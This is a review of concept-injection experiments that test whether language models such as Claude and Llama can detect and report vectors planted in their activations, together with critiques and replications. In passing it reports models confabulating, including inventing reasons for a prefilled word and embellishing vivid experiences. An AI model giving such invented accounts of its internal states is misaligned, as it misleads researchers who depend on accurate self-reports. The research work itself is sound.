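# Concept injection and introspection in language models: alternative explanations, critiques and replications

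## How concept injection works and what else could explain its results

Introspection is the capacity to observe and report on one's own mental states, as people do when they answer a question like "what's on your mind?" Philosophers and psychologists still disagree about how it works. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) describes opinions ranging from the view that introspection is closely linked to consciousness to the view that it is an elaborate illusion. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude, also produce sentences about their own thoughts, but those sentences alone are weak evidence of introspection. The models learned from an enormous body of human writing, much of it by people describing their inner lives, so they can reproduce such descriptions whether or not anything inside them corresponds to the words.

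Concept injection gets around this problem. An experimenter plants a known pattern in the model's internal activity, asks the model whether anything is there, and compares the answer with what was planted. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, first published the method in October 2025. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that the best Claude models noticed and named the planted concept in roughly 20 percent of trials at the most favourable settings. The experiment requires access to a model's internals, which nobody outside Anthropic has for Claude, so other researchers have turned to open-weight models, whose parameters are public. Most of them agree that injection can make a model say it detects an injected thought, but they disagree about what that answer is evidence of.

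### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers (Google's Gemma 3 27B has 62). Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream and its numbers at any given point activations. Each layer has two main parts. Attention copies information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, or MLP, transforms the information already at the current token. Because layers add to the stream and don't replace it, a vector that an experimenter adds at layer 37 is still available to every later layer.

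After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into one raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and a sampler picks a token at random according to those probabilities. The process then repeats with the new token added to the text.

For a yes-or-no question, the logit difference is the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". If the difference is d, "yes" is e^d times as likely as "no". At −6, "no" is about 400 times as likely as "yes"; at −3, about 20 times. An injection that moves the difference from −6 to −3 has changed a good deal inside the model, but the printed answer will still nearly always be "no", so many of the follow-up studies measure logits as well as counting answers. Some also use the logit lens, which decodes a middle layer as if it were the last one, to see which word scores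 highest at that layer.

Training also affects the results. Pre-training produces a base model, which predicts text. Post-training turns the base model into a chat assistant and gives it habits, such as answering with a fairly firm "no" when a user asks whether anything strange is happening in its mind.

Researchers were steering language models before the introspection experiments. They had found that many concepts correspond roughly to directions in activation space, so adding the right vector to the residual stream changes what the model writes about. For example, a model mildly steered toward "ocean" might mention walks on the beach when asked about its hobbies. Concept injection steers the model in the same way and also asks it about the steering.

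### The protocol

The experimenter starts by building a concept vector. Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about {word}." for each of 50 words and recorded the activations at one layer, on the last token before the model's reply. From the recording for a given word he subtracted the average over other words:

v = (activations on the concept) − (baseline activations)

The subtraction cancels whatever the prompts have in common, such as being a request in English, and leaves what is specific to the word. A vector can also be computed from a pair of texts that differ in a single respect. Lindsey made the "all caps" vector by subtracting the activations on a control prompt from those on a prompt in capitals.

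The subtraction may leave more than the intended concept. In *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, Derek Shiller points out that when a model is about to answer "Tell me about oceans", its activations may represent not only oceans but also something like an intention to talk about them, or an expectation that the user wants to hear about them. The vector would pick those up too. Lindsey also lists as a limitation of his study that a concept vector may carry meanings besides the intended one.

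Next comes the injection itself. At one chosen layer, the experimenter replaces the residual stream h with

h′ = h + s · v

where s is the injection strength. Too small an s changes nothing that anyone can see in the answer. Too large an s produces what Lindsey calls "brain damage": with "dust" at high strength, the model reported a faint speck of dust, as if it could see one, and stronger injections gave garbled text. Values of s don't carry over from one model to another, since the vectors and the residual streams differ in size.

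The prompt also explains the experiment to the model. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prints it in full. The user says they are an interpretability researcher who can access the model's neural network and inject patterns, or "thoughts", into its mind. They add that half of the trials will contain an injected thought about a specific word and the other half will be controls. After the model's scripted reply, "Ok.", the user asks, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" In Lindsey's version, the injection begins at the line break just before the words "Trial 1" and continues while the model writes its answer. Control trials use the same text without an injection.

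A second language model grades the replies. To count as a success in Lindsey's scoring, a reply has to say that there is an injected thought, name the right concept, make the claim of detection before it mentions the concept, and be coherent. Later studies pull these requirements apart. Macar and colleagues define four rates, and most of the arguments in this field concern one or another of them:

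| Measure | Share of which trials |
|---|---|
| Detection rate | Injection trials on which the model claims to detect a thought |
| False positive rate | Control trials on which the model makes the same claim |
| Introspection rate | Injection trials on which the model both claims detection and names the concept |
| Forced identification rate | Injection trials on which the model names the concept after the experimenter has written the start of its answer, "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" |

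A detection rate is informative only alongside the false positive rate, since a model that always says "yes" detects every injection. The detection rate also depends on how a study treats garbled replies. Macar and colleagues' grader counts them as failures to detect, while Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, exclude them before computing rates. If 100 injections yield 40 garbled replies and 15 coherent claims of detection, the detection rate is 15 percent by the first method and 25 percent by the second, so percentages from different studies are not always comparable.

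### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective awareness if it meets four criteria.

- Accuracy: the description is true.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer because its training data contained that sentence is accurate without being grounded.
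- Internality: the influence of the state on the description runs inside the model and not through text the model has already written. If a model works out that someone has jailbroken it by looking at its own odd replies earlier in the conversation, that fails the test.
- Metacognitive representation: the model has internally registered a fact about its own state, for example that it has a thought about love, before or while it reports that fact. The report must not be the mere spilling over of the state into words.

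Lindsey motivates the last requirement with a thought experiment. A model is asked what it is thinking about while being stimulated in a way that inclines it to say "love". It begins "I am thinking about", because that is how answers to such questions begin, and the stimulation then leads it to add "love". The answer is accurate, it is grounded because a different stimulation would have produced a different word, and nothing in the model's earlier output gave it away. But the model did not need to recognize its own state at any point before it produced the last word. Shiller makes the same point by noting that nobody would test whether people can introspect on pain by pinching them and treating "ouch" as a considered answer.

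Naming the injected concept proves little, so most of the dispute is over whether the model detects the injection. Macar and colleagues note that if one adds a "bread" direction at a late layer, it is unsurprising that the model can output the word "bread". But a vector for bread has no obvious connection with the word "yes". When the model says "yes" to being asked whether it detects an injected thought, Lindsey reasons that it must first have represented, in some form, that it has a thought that doesn't belong, and then turned that into an answer. He calls this indirect evidence, and he lists the fact that he does not demonstrate metacognitive representation directly as an important limitation.

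The design does secure what philosophers call privileged access, meaning information about a model's state that nobody could recover from its input or output alone. Injection and control trials have identical text, so a reader of the prompt can't tell them apart. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept this in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, but their stricter standard for introspection requires the report to come from a second-order representation, a state that represents another state. It remains open whether an injected vector could lead the model to say "yes" without Lindsey's extra step.

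### The rival explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is a general bias toward "yes". Injection might push the model toward "yes" on any question, and "yes" is the right answer to the question the experiment asks. If so, the same injection should also push the model toward "yes" on questions unrelated to its mind. Victor Godet, in *Introspection or confusion?* (2025), proposed "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" as such a control. He also warned against comparing only the printed answers. In a hypothetical example, the logit difference between "yes" and "no" starts at −3 for the injection question and −8 for the arithmetic question, and injection adds 5 to each. The differences become +2 and −3, so the model answers "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second. This looks like introspection, even though injection shifted both logit differences by the same amount.

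A narrower version of the yes-bias explanation is that injection biases the model toward "yes" only on prompts of this form. The prompt tells the model that there is a 50% chance of a hidden manipulation and asks whether one is present, which makes "yes" more plausible than it would be for an arithmetic question. The model could therefore keep answering "no" to questions about arithmetic or geography under injection, and the bias would seem to be ruled out. To expose this bias, a control question needs the same preamble and odds but has to ask about something else. If this bias explains the results, the effect should also disappear when the answer isn't "yes" or "no", for example when the model has to say which of five sentences received the injection.

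Injection might also lower the model's confidence in any answer. This is easy to confuse with a yes-bias, because both turn a firm "no" into a hesitant one. Godet explains that logit differences average around zero, so if a model starts far on the "no" side, almost any disturbance will move it back toward the middle. The two explanations predict different results for questions to which the model firmly answers "yes". A yes-bias would leave those answers unchanged or strengthen them, while a loss of confidence would weaken them. For example, a loss of confidence might lower a logit difference of +8 to +4 and raise one of −8 to −4. The size of the shift should depend on how firm the initial answer was, and a random vector of suitable strength should work about as well as a meaningful one.

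The model may name the injected concept only because steering makes the word for it likely, as in the "love" example. Shiller illustrates this with invented dialogues in which a "tomato" vector is active. The model tells a joke about a tomato when asked for a joke, picks Warhol's soup cans, the tomato ones, when asked for a favourite painting, and describes a vision of red tomatoes when asked about an injected concept. If this explanation is right, the concept should turn up about as often in answer to any question that leaves room for it, even when the model denies detecting anything. In one of Lindsey's examples, the model had "ocean" injected and said that it detected no injected thought, and then that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. Correct names should also become rarer if the experimenter switches the injection off before the model starts to write, and wrong guesses should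 have no particular relation to the injected concept.

Singh and colleagues argue that the results reflect generic anomaly detection, a sensitivity to anything unusual, whatever its source. If every trial is either normal or contains an injection, a model that notices only that something is odd will give the same answers as one that notices a change to its activations, so its score doesn't reveal which of them it is. A strange prompt with no injection can separate the two, because a model that detects oddness in general should report an injection there too, while one that detects injections specifically should answer "no". Lindsey also suggests anomaly detection as a possible mechanism, which would compare activations with those expected from the context. His disagreement with Singh and colleagues is therefore mostly about how specific the mechanism is and whether it should be called introspection.

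Lederman and Mahowald consider a more indirect way a model could detect an injection, which they call probability matching. A model steered toward "ocean" assigns high probability to text about oceans, but its prompt is about interpretability research and its own previous turn was just "Ok." The steered model assigns this text low probability, and from that it could infer that someone has tampered with it. They compare this to learning that one is drunk by seeing the room spin rather than by feeling drunk. Because the inference is about the text, it should work equally well for another model's text. If the steered model is shown a transcript of the same conversation with another model and asked whether that model received an injection, it should say "yes" as often as it does about itself.

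Finally, the model might detect the injection by reading its own output. This sometimes happened with late-layer injections in Lindsey's study. In one case, the model denied any injected thought, began to describe its mental state, wrote "amphitheaters" where the word made no sense, remarked that this was odd and changed its answer to "yes". If this explanation is right, detection should come only after the concept, or some other peculiarity, has appeared in the text. It can't explain a "yes" that is the first word of the reply. To exclude cases where the model relies on its own output, Lindsey requires the claim of detection to come before the concept appears.

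### Causal bypassing

Several of these explanations share a structure that Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett call causal bypassing. In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (2025), they write that researchers usually try to show that a report is grounded in an internal state by intervening on the state and checking whether the report changes with it. But the intervention may produce an accurate report by a route that does not pass through that state.

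Morris and Plunkett's point is easiest to see with fine-tuning. If researchers train a model to prefer risky gambles and it then describes itself as risk-seeking, the description is correct and the training caused it. But the same training examples could have separately taught the model to prefer gambles and to call itself risk-seeking, with neither depending on the other. Morris and Plunkett think the difference matters in practice, because a self-description that depends on the state it describes is more likely to stay accurate when that state changes in a new situation.

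When they wrote the post, they thought that Lindsey's detection question was the only existing experiment that effectively ruled out a bypass. A vector for "all caps" has nothing to do with the concept of being injected, so they saw no way for it to produce a report of injection except through the altered state. But they thought identification was highly susceptible to a bypass, the clearest case being a vector that makes the model say "bread".

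Shiller objected in the comments with an analogy. A playwright will win $1,000 for working the word "aardvark" naturally into a play that includes a scene about direct brain stimulation. When the surgeon in the scene asks whether the patient feels anything, the playwright has the patient say yes, they see an aardvark. The "yes" comes first, but the playwright includes it only to set up the word "aardvark", regardless of what the patient feels. If steering similarly inclines the model to bring in the concept with as little disruption as possible, then "yes" is just the most natural way to do that. This would require planning, and Shiller cites earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues which found that language models prepare for words some way ahead. Morris and Plunkett then added a note to their post saying that even the detection question might have this problem.

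The objection assumes that the model says "yes" because that is the best way to start talking about the concept, and this can be tested. Lindsey changed the end of the prompt to tell the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detects nothing, so it can mention aardvarks whether it answers "yes" or "no". Shiller reports that this made little difference to the results and considers it decent evidence for Lindsey's interpretation, but notes that injection can disrupt a model's default answers in ways nobody understands well. Someone replying in the same discussion proposed a harder test, in which the prompt says that the injected thoughts are about some topic X and the experimenter injects something else. A model that says "yes" only because it leads to the injected concept should then be more likely to say "no". Macar and colleagues used another variant, a prompt that rewards detection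 but penalizes mentioning any concept.

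## The original Claude experiment: how large the effect is and how the settings were chosen

Lindsey asked nine production Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1, the detection question. For each model he tried four injection strengths (1, 2, 4 and 8) at roughly evenly spaced layers, with 50 trials for each combination. At the best combination, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 claimed to detect a thought and then named the right concept in about 20 percent of trials. In 100 control trials per model, none of the nine claimed to detect anything.

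The best models succeed only about 20 percent of the time, as Lindsey himself stresses. That figure is also the best result from a search over many settings, and picking the best result tends to overstate the effect.

### What the search does to the number

Even if Lindsey had tested only one setting, 10 successes in 50 trials (20 percent) would be compatible with a true rate from about 11 to 33 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval). Picking the best of many settings also makes the estimate too high on average, because the highest-scoring setting usually did well partly by chance.

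An invented example gives a sense of how large this effect can be. Suppose there are 40 settings, say ten layers at four strengths, and the true success rate is exactly 10 percent in every one of them. With 50 trials each, a typical setting will show 5 successes. Some will show 3 and some 8. The probability that a given setting reaches 10 or more is about 2.5 percent, and the probability that at least one of the 40 does is

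1 − (1 − 0.025)^40 ≈ 0.63

The best of the 40 will show 20 percent on average, twice the true rate.

But the example assumes a true rate of 10 percent, which is already a real effect if the model never claims a detection without an injection. Searching across settings can inflate such an effect, but it would be very unlikely to produce one where none exists. If injection did nothing and the model claimed a detection in 3 percent of trials regardless, the chance that any of the 40 settings would reach 10 successes would be below 1 in 10,000, even if every claim named the right concept.

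The pattern across settings is also evidence against luck as the full explanation. If the best layer were only a lucky draw, its neighbours would do no better than other layers, and the best layer would change from one experiment to the next. In most of the models, the success rate peaks somewhere in the latter half of the layers. In Opus 4.1, it peaks about two thirds of the way through, where strengths 2 and 4 do about equally well. Lindsey describes this peak as unusually sharp, and luck could also produce a single sharp peak, so the shape of the curve is weaker evidence against luck in Opus 4.1 than in a model with a broader peak. However, the same layer also did best in a separate test, described below, in which the model had to report an injected word while reading a sentence.

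The paper's comparison of concept types is its closest thing to a test on fresh data. Lindsey kept the layer and strength he had already found to be best for Opus 4.1 and injected vectors for 50 famous people, 50 countries, 50 concrete nouns, 50 abstract nouns and 50 verbs, most of them absent from the original word list. The model had some successes in all five categories and did best on abstract nouns such as "justice", "betrayal" and "tradition". The reason is unclear, but the strength that works varies from concept to concept, so a single setting may suit some categories better than others.

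That variation may have lowered the 20 percent figure, which the search inflated. The model missed some concepts at strengths that were sufficient for others, so tuning the strength separately for each concept might give a rate above 20 percent. The variation also means that the model doesn't necessarily have a one-in-five chance of noticing any given concept. It may notice a few nearly every time and others never.

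### The examples at the front of the paper

The best-known replies come from a different, smaller set of trials. Lindsey made vectors for ideas such as "all caps", "shutdown" and "appreciation" from pairs of texts. He says he cherry-picked these examples, meaning that he chose the text pairs and injection strengths non-randomly. The model wrote each reply at temperature 0, where it always takes the most likely token, so he did not pick among replies. He adds that such examples were not especially hard to find.

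The example transcripts are good evidence that the effect exists but poor evidence of how often it occurs. They can also make the model's reports seem richer than the experiment can verify. With "constellations" injected, Opus 4.1 claimed a sudden awareness of Orion and the Big Dipper appearing vividly in its processing. Lindsey can verify that a concept related to constellations was injected, but not the vividness. He warns that such details may be embellishments, as may the emotional reactions the model described in the "shutdown" and "appreciation" trials.

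The grading is also lenient in some ways. The instructions to the grader, Claude Sonnet 4, list "I find myself being drawn to the idea of {word}" as an acceptable success, although a steered model might write that sentence without having noticed an injection. The model may also claim detection at the same time as it mentions the concept, rather than before. On the other hand, the grader rejects "Yes, I detect a {word}" because the model may mean a physical object rather than a thought. It isn't obvious whether a stricter grader would change the total much.

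### How close to zero the false positives are

A model that produced no false positives in 100 control trials could still have a false positive rate of up to about 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false positives in 100 independent trials is (1 − p)^100, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.03. Pooling the nine models would lower the bound to about 0.3 percent, but only if they all share the same rate.

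If a model detects 20 percent of injections and raises a false alarm on 3 percent of controls, about 87 percent of its claims to have detected an injection would be correct in an experiment where half the trials contain one. The same model would be of little use for spotting rare tampering, because only about 6 percent of its claims would be correct if one conversation in a hundred contained an injection.

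A model that guessed from the 50 percent odds stated in the prompt would say "yes" about half the time. The production models never say "yes" on control trials, where nothing is injected, so they must be strongly biased toward "no". Much of this bias appears to come from post-training. Lindsey also tested unreleased "helpful-only" variants, which Anthropic built from the same base models but trained to avoid refusals, with less emphasis on harmlessness and honesty. Some of these variants often claimed to detect a thought on control trials. The helpful-only version of Opus 4 most often named "apple" and "elephant".

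Yet the helpful-only versions of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 also named injected concepts significantly more often than they raised false alarms. Some older production models were reluctant to take part in the exercise, and Lindsey concludes that post-training can hide an ability as well as bring it out.

Base models, which have had no post-training, did worst. They had fairly high false positive rates, and none had a net score above zero. Lindsey takes this to show that post-training is key to strong performance, but the scoring makes the result look somewhat more negative than it is. The net score counts a detection as a success only if the model names the right concept, but it subtracts every false alarm, whatever concept the model names. If a base model claimed a detection in 40 of 100 control trials and 60 of 100 injection trials, and named the right concept in 30 of those 60, its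 net score would be −10 percentage points, even though injection had raised its rate of claims by 20 percentage points.

Lindsey suggests that introspection may improve as models become more capable, since Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, performed best. This is weak support, because the two are successive versions of one model and he found no strong relationship between capability and performance among the other seven. He also notes as a limitation that Claude models differ in pre-training, post-training and many other ways he didn't control for, so he can't say which difference matters.

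### What changes when the question changes

Lindsey tested whether injection merely flips "no" to "yes" by injecting the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 twenty other questions whose correct answer is "no". Half were factual, such as "Do most spiders have six legs?", and half were about the model itself, such as "Do you get tired?" and "Can you predict the future?" The rate of "yes" answers did not rise. At high strengths the replies became incoherent, neither affirmative nor negative, but this did not happen at strength 2, where detection worked best.

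This is good evidence against a bias strong enough to turn any "no" into a "yes". A weaker bias could remain, since a shift in the logits too small to change the printed answers would go unnoticed. Claude is also likely to be confident about the answers to all the questions.

Other wordings of the introspective question gave very different figures:

| What Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 | What he counted | Result |
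|---|---|---|
| The standard question about an injected thought | Claiming detection and naming the concept | About 20% with injection |
| The same, with an invitation to discuss any concept if nothing is detected | Detection | 18% of 50 trials with injection |
| "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" | Any affirmative answer | 42% of 50 trials with injection, 20% without |
| "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" | A reply suggestive of introspective awareness | 2 of 50 trials with injection |
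| Twenty unrelated questions | Any affirmative answer | No increase with injection |

The variant in the second row, which bears on the playwright objection, produced a rate of 18 percent, close to the original 20 percent. With 50 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 31 percent, so the test could have missed a moderate drop. The result still makes it unlikely that a tendency to mention the concept accounts for most of the "yes" answers.

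The prompt in the third row does not mention injected thoughts, and the 42 percent counts every affirmative answer, not only detections. Opus 4.1 answered affirmatively 20 percent of the time with no injection, so injection increased the rate by 22 percentage points. Only two of the 50 replies contained anything that Lindsey considered suggestive of introspection. In one, with "amphitheaters" injected, the model described concert halls layered within its processing. In the other, with "memories" injected, it described "different textures of remembering".

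The 22 points have two possible explanations. The model may have detected that something was off without being able to say what. Or injection may push the model toward "yes", with a visible effect here because the model was already unsure, but not on questions with obvious answers, such as how many legs spiders have. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. That would require control questions about something other than the model's state on which it also says "yes" about a fifth of the time, and Lindsey's twenty control questions were not chosen for that. The result also means that the near-zero false positive rate is specific to the standard question and doesn't hold for Claude's self-reports in general.

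Lindsey also asked two even more open-ended questions, what the model was thinking about and what was going on in its mind, while adding the vector at every token. Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 were significantly more likely than the other models to say they were thinking about the injected concept. He considers these successes less impressive than the detection results, because an impulse to talk about the concept would be enough to produce them.

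### Two other injection tests in the paper

Lindsey also used concept injection in two experiments that don't ask whether anything has been injected.

In the first, he showed the model a sentence, such as one about a clock ticking on a wall, and injected an unrelated concept such as "bread" over the sentence's tokens. He then asked it either to say what word it thought about while reading the sentence or to repeat the sentence exactly. A grader matched the reported word against a list of ten, so guessing would succeed 10 percent of the time. All the models got both right well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. This makes it unlikely that the injection simply causes the model to misread its prompt as containing the word "bread".

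However, Lindsey found informally that removing "Answer immediately" from the prompt substantially reduced the Opus models' performance. Because the models are asked for a word, the test also doesn't measure whether they notice the injected concept.

The second experiment depends on prefilling, a feature that lets a user write the beginning of the model's reply. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and prefilled an unrelated answer, such as "bread". In the next turn he asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Normally the model said it was an accident. When he injected the "bread" vector over the original sentence, before the prefilled answer, the model more often said it had meant to say the word, sometimes inventing an explanation for why bread had come to mind.

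A general push toward agreement would not explain this, because Lindsey compared the result with injections of a random other word as well as with no injection. Injecting the matching concept after the prefilled answer didn't have a similar effect either, so the model's answer depends on what was active before the word appeared. Lindsey interprets this as the model consulting a record of what it had been about to say. A less striking possibility is that the injection makes bread seem relevant to the sentence, and the model then judges that "bread" was a reasonable answer to have given. That would still use internal information, but it need not involve representing an intention.

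The best layer for this effect in Opus 4.1 was slightly over halfway through the model, and the layer that worked best for the detection question was ineffective here. Lindsey infers that models introspect through several separate mechanisms, used in different contexts, rather than through a single faculty.

### Which mechanisms could produce the result

Lindsey looks for the simplest mechanisms that could explain his findings. His main candidate for how the model detects an injection is an anomaly detector. A neuron in an MLP layer can respond when the activation along one direction is larger than usual. A layer with many such neurons, each responding to a different direction, could signal an anomaly, and later layers could turn that signal into a "yes". The real mechanism would have to be more elaborate, because what counts as usual depends on the prompt. For example, strong activity along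 an "ocean" direction is normal in a conversation about sailing but not in one about interpretability research.

Random vectors, which stand for no known concept, produced no detections until Lindsey made them as long as a concept vector at strength 8. At that length, they produced detections in 9 of 100 trials. These 9 count only the model's claims to detect an injection, since a random vector has no concept for it to name correctly. If the mechanism responded equally to any disturbance of a given size, or if injection worked purely by lowering the model's confidence, random vectors should have been detected about as often as concept vectors of the same length at lower strengths too. They weren't, which suggests that the detector is tuned to certain directions. Lindsey infers something similar from the model detecting some concepts more easily than others.

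But concept vectors with their signs reversed, which like random vectors have no obvious meaning, worked about as well as ordinary ones at strength 4. The effect seems to depend on the disturbance lying along a direction the model uses, whichever way it points. With both random and reversed vectors, the model named things like "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania" in no discernible pattern. Lindsey suspects that the model made up the names, but allows that the detection may still have been genuine.

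It is also unclear why a model would have such a detector. As far as the paper describes, nobody injected concepts into Claude during training, so the mechanism must have developed for some other purpose. Lindsey told the news site Transformer, in *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, that he found it interesting that the ability "emerged without training". For the prefilling experiment, he suggests that tracking how likely each word was, given the preceding text, helps a model predict text and may help a chat assistant recognize words that a user has inserted into its response. Attention could do this by comparing the word that appeared with the model's earlier prediction. He offers no comparable explanation for the detection of injected concepts.

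### Injection in a newer Claude model

Anthropic published further injection results in July 2026, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) adapted Lindsey's prompt but wrote the beginning of the model's answer themselves, so that it already claimed to have detected a thought. Their experiment therefore measures how often Sonnet 4.5 can name an injected concept, not how often it would notice one.

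Without any injection, the model's most likely answer was "elephant", one of the two concepts that helpful-only Opus 4 named most often in its false alarms. The team traced the source of this answer with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. For each token in the vocabulary, the lens finds a direction in the residual stream that, on average over a large sample of texts, makes the model more likely to write that token now or later. The "elephant" direction was already active while the model read the question, at the comma after "If so". This suggested that the model was answering with whatever concept happened to be active in that part of the prompt.

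To test this, they added the lens direction for another word, such as "lightning", to the tokens of the user's message. The model named the injected word in most trials, and the word appeared only where the name of the detected thought belonged in the answer.

The experimenters injected nothing while the model was answering, so the information had to come from earlier tokens through attention. This bears on the suspicion that a model names the concept only because steering keeps pushing the word into its output. Gurnee and colleagues identified about 1 percent of the attention heads in the middle layers as especially good at copying word-like directions from one token to another. When they switched these heads off, the rate of correct reports fell from 54 percent to 9 percent. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads didn't reduce it.

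They then tested which part of a concept vector leads to correct reports. They built vectors with Lindsey's "Tell me about" method and split each one into a word-like component, made of up to 16 lens directions, and a remainder. The word-like component accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance, yet it produced correct reports almost as often as the pure lens directions did. The remainder, scaled to the same size, produced few correct reports, even at several times the strength. Its small effect nearly vanished when they prevented later layers from rebuilding the word-like component from it.

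So most of what an experimenter adds in a typical concept injection contributes almost nothing to naming the concept. The experiment can't show whether it helps the model notice the injection, because the claim of detection was prefilled. An anomaly detector might well respond to that other 93 percent of what is added. The mechanism the team found for naming doesn't require the model to represent the concept as its own thought. The model could name it by looking up the most active concept in the prompt, as the "elephant" answers illustrate.

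After a year of follow-up work on other models, Shiller (2026) argued in *LLM Introspection* that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection in open-weight models, so researchers with special access now have to show that their models are different.

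## Llama 3.1 8B: a general lean toward "yes", and tests that avoid it

Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight Meta model with 8 billion parameters, is much smaller than Claude Opus 4. But in December 2025, Ely Hahami of Harvard and several co-authors reported that it did about as well as Opus 4 on Lindsey's test. Llama reported an injected thought and named the right concept about 20 percent of the time. In March 2026 they released a heavily revised version of the study, concluding that the model's apparent ability to detect injections came from a general push toward "yes". But they also found that Llama often correctly identified which of several sentences had received an injection, which a push toward "yes" can't explain.

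### The first version

The team used ten concepts, of which five were nouns from Lindsey's study, such as "dust" and "trumpets", and five were more abstract, such as recursion and betrayal. They injected each concept in 48 combinations of four layers, three strengths, two ways of computing the vector and two choices of which tokens to inject. Llama generated one reply per concept for each combination, at temperature 0. A success rate of 20 percent at a single combination would mean two concepts out of ten, which is compatible with a true rate from about 3 to 56 percent. The match with Claude's figure is therefore weak evidence that the two models are equally good at the task.

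Small changes to the question made most of the successes disappear. In one variant, the team told Llama that it might be experiencing an injected thought and asked it to identify, with a single letter, which of ten concepts was influencing its thoughts. Injecting "dust" makes the word "dust" more likely, but it doesn't obviously favour the letter listed next to it. We would expect this drop if Llama had named concepts in the original test only because steering made the words likely. However, steering may also make it hard for a small model to match a concept to a letter, so the failure doesn't prove that Llama had no information about the injection.

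Llama did better when the team told it that they had injected a thought and asked whether the injection was weak (1 to 5), moderate (5 to 10), strong (10 to 15) or very strong (15 or more). It chose correctly up to 70 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. That baseline is slightly too low, because the team used only the strengths 4, 9 and 16. "Strong" was therefore never the right answer, and a model that always said "moderate" would have been right a third of the time.

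A bigger problem is that stronger injections have larger side effects of every kind, and one of these could make the model more likely to say "very strong" without estimating the injection's strength. For instance, weak injections might leave Llama's default answer in place, while strong ones push it toward more dramatic language.

### What the revision changed

The revision kept the model and the ten concepts but replaced the tests:

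| | December 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Written replies, graded by another language model | Logits of the possible answers |
| Detection | How often Llama claimed detection and named the concept | How far injection moved Llama toward "yes", compared with an unrelated question |
| Strength | Choosing one of four categories | Saying which of two sentences received the stronger injection |
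| Location | Not tested | Saying which of ten sentences received the injection |

The first version couldn't rule out a push toward "yes", so the new detection test measures it. The prompt says that the experimenter may or may not inject a thought at a certain sentence, shows the sentence and asks whether the model detected one there. For the control, the team made the same injection and asked a question such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" or "Is the Earth flat?" For each question, they calculated how far the injection moved the logit difference d between "yes" and "no":

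shift = d (with injection) − d (without injection)

net signal = shift on the detection question − shift on the control question

Each shift is measured from that question's own starting point, so it doesn't matter if Llama starts out much further toward "no" on one question than on the other. A model that detects injections should have a clearly positive net signal. Llama's was close to zero at all 40 combinations of eight layers and five strengths. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) reports that, across the same 40 combinations, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and the net signal averaged −0.006, which changes the odds of "yes" by less than 1 percent.

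At these settings, Llama's answer to the detection question carries no more information about the injection than its answer about the shape of the Earth. The first version used strengths of up to 16, compared with 5 in the control, and kept injecting while Llama wrote its answer, so the control isn't quite a retest of the original 20 percent. The experiment also can't fully separate a push toward "yes" from a loss of confidence, because the correct answer to every control question was "no". But a loss of confidence should move a firm "no" further than a hesitant one, so the equal shifts count against that explanation unless Llama was about equally sure of both answers.

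Godet had found much the same in other small models. In *Introspection or confusion?*, he injected an "all caps" vector into Mistral's 22-billion-parameter model and used his arithmetic question as the control. Both logit differences rose in the same pattern as he increased the strength, and they varied together across layers. Smaller Qwen and Llama models behaved the same way. *Introspection or entropy?* applies a similar control to other open-weight models.

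A commenter on Godet's post repeated his comparison on Google's Gemma 2 models and found that the pattern depended on the concept. With "sandwich" or "logic", some injection strengths shifted answers to the detection question toward "yes" more than answers to the control question. With "water", the two shifted together. There were more examples of separation in the larger model, which has 27 billion parameters. The results are selected graphs, not a count over many concepts, so they show that the two answers can shift separately but not how often this happens.

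Hahami and his co-authors suggest that larger models may not have the bias, since Lindsey saw no increase in "yes" answers when he asked Claude unrelated questions. But Lindsey counted only Claude's written answers, and nobody has published the logit comparison for Claude that Hahami's team made for Llama.

### Comparing injections of equal size

Yes-or-no detection tests compare a disturbed model with an undisturbed one, so any effect of the disturbance can look like detection. Godet, a physicist at the French research organisation CNRS, proposed asking for a fact about the injection that is unrelated to the concept, such as whether the injection is in the first or second half of the prompt. The disturbance is of similar size in either case, so if the model's answers still match the injection's location, the size of the disturbance can't be the reason.

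Godet tried this in *Introspection via localization* (December 2025). The prompt explains concept injection, lists five short sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly", and asks where the injected thought is. He also wrote the beginning of the model's answer, "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It is located in SENTENCE", so the model only has to supply a number. He injected a vector into all the tokens of one sentence, recorded the answer, and repeated this with the same vector for each of the other four sentences.

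A push toward "yes" doesn't improve the model's accuracy here, because "yes" is already written. Accuracy also doesn't improve if a push raises the scores of all five numbers equally, or if a loss of confidence moves the scores closer together without changing their order, because the highest score stays the highest. The rotation controls for other biases. If a model tends to answer "2", or if a particular concept makes it say "2", it will be right once in five tries, which is the chance rate of 20 percent.

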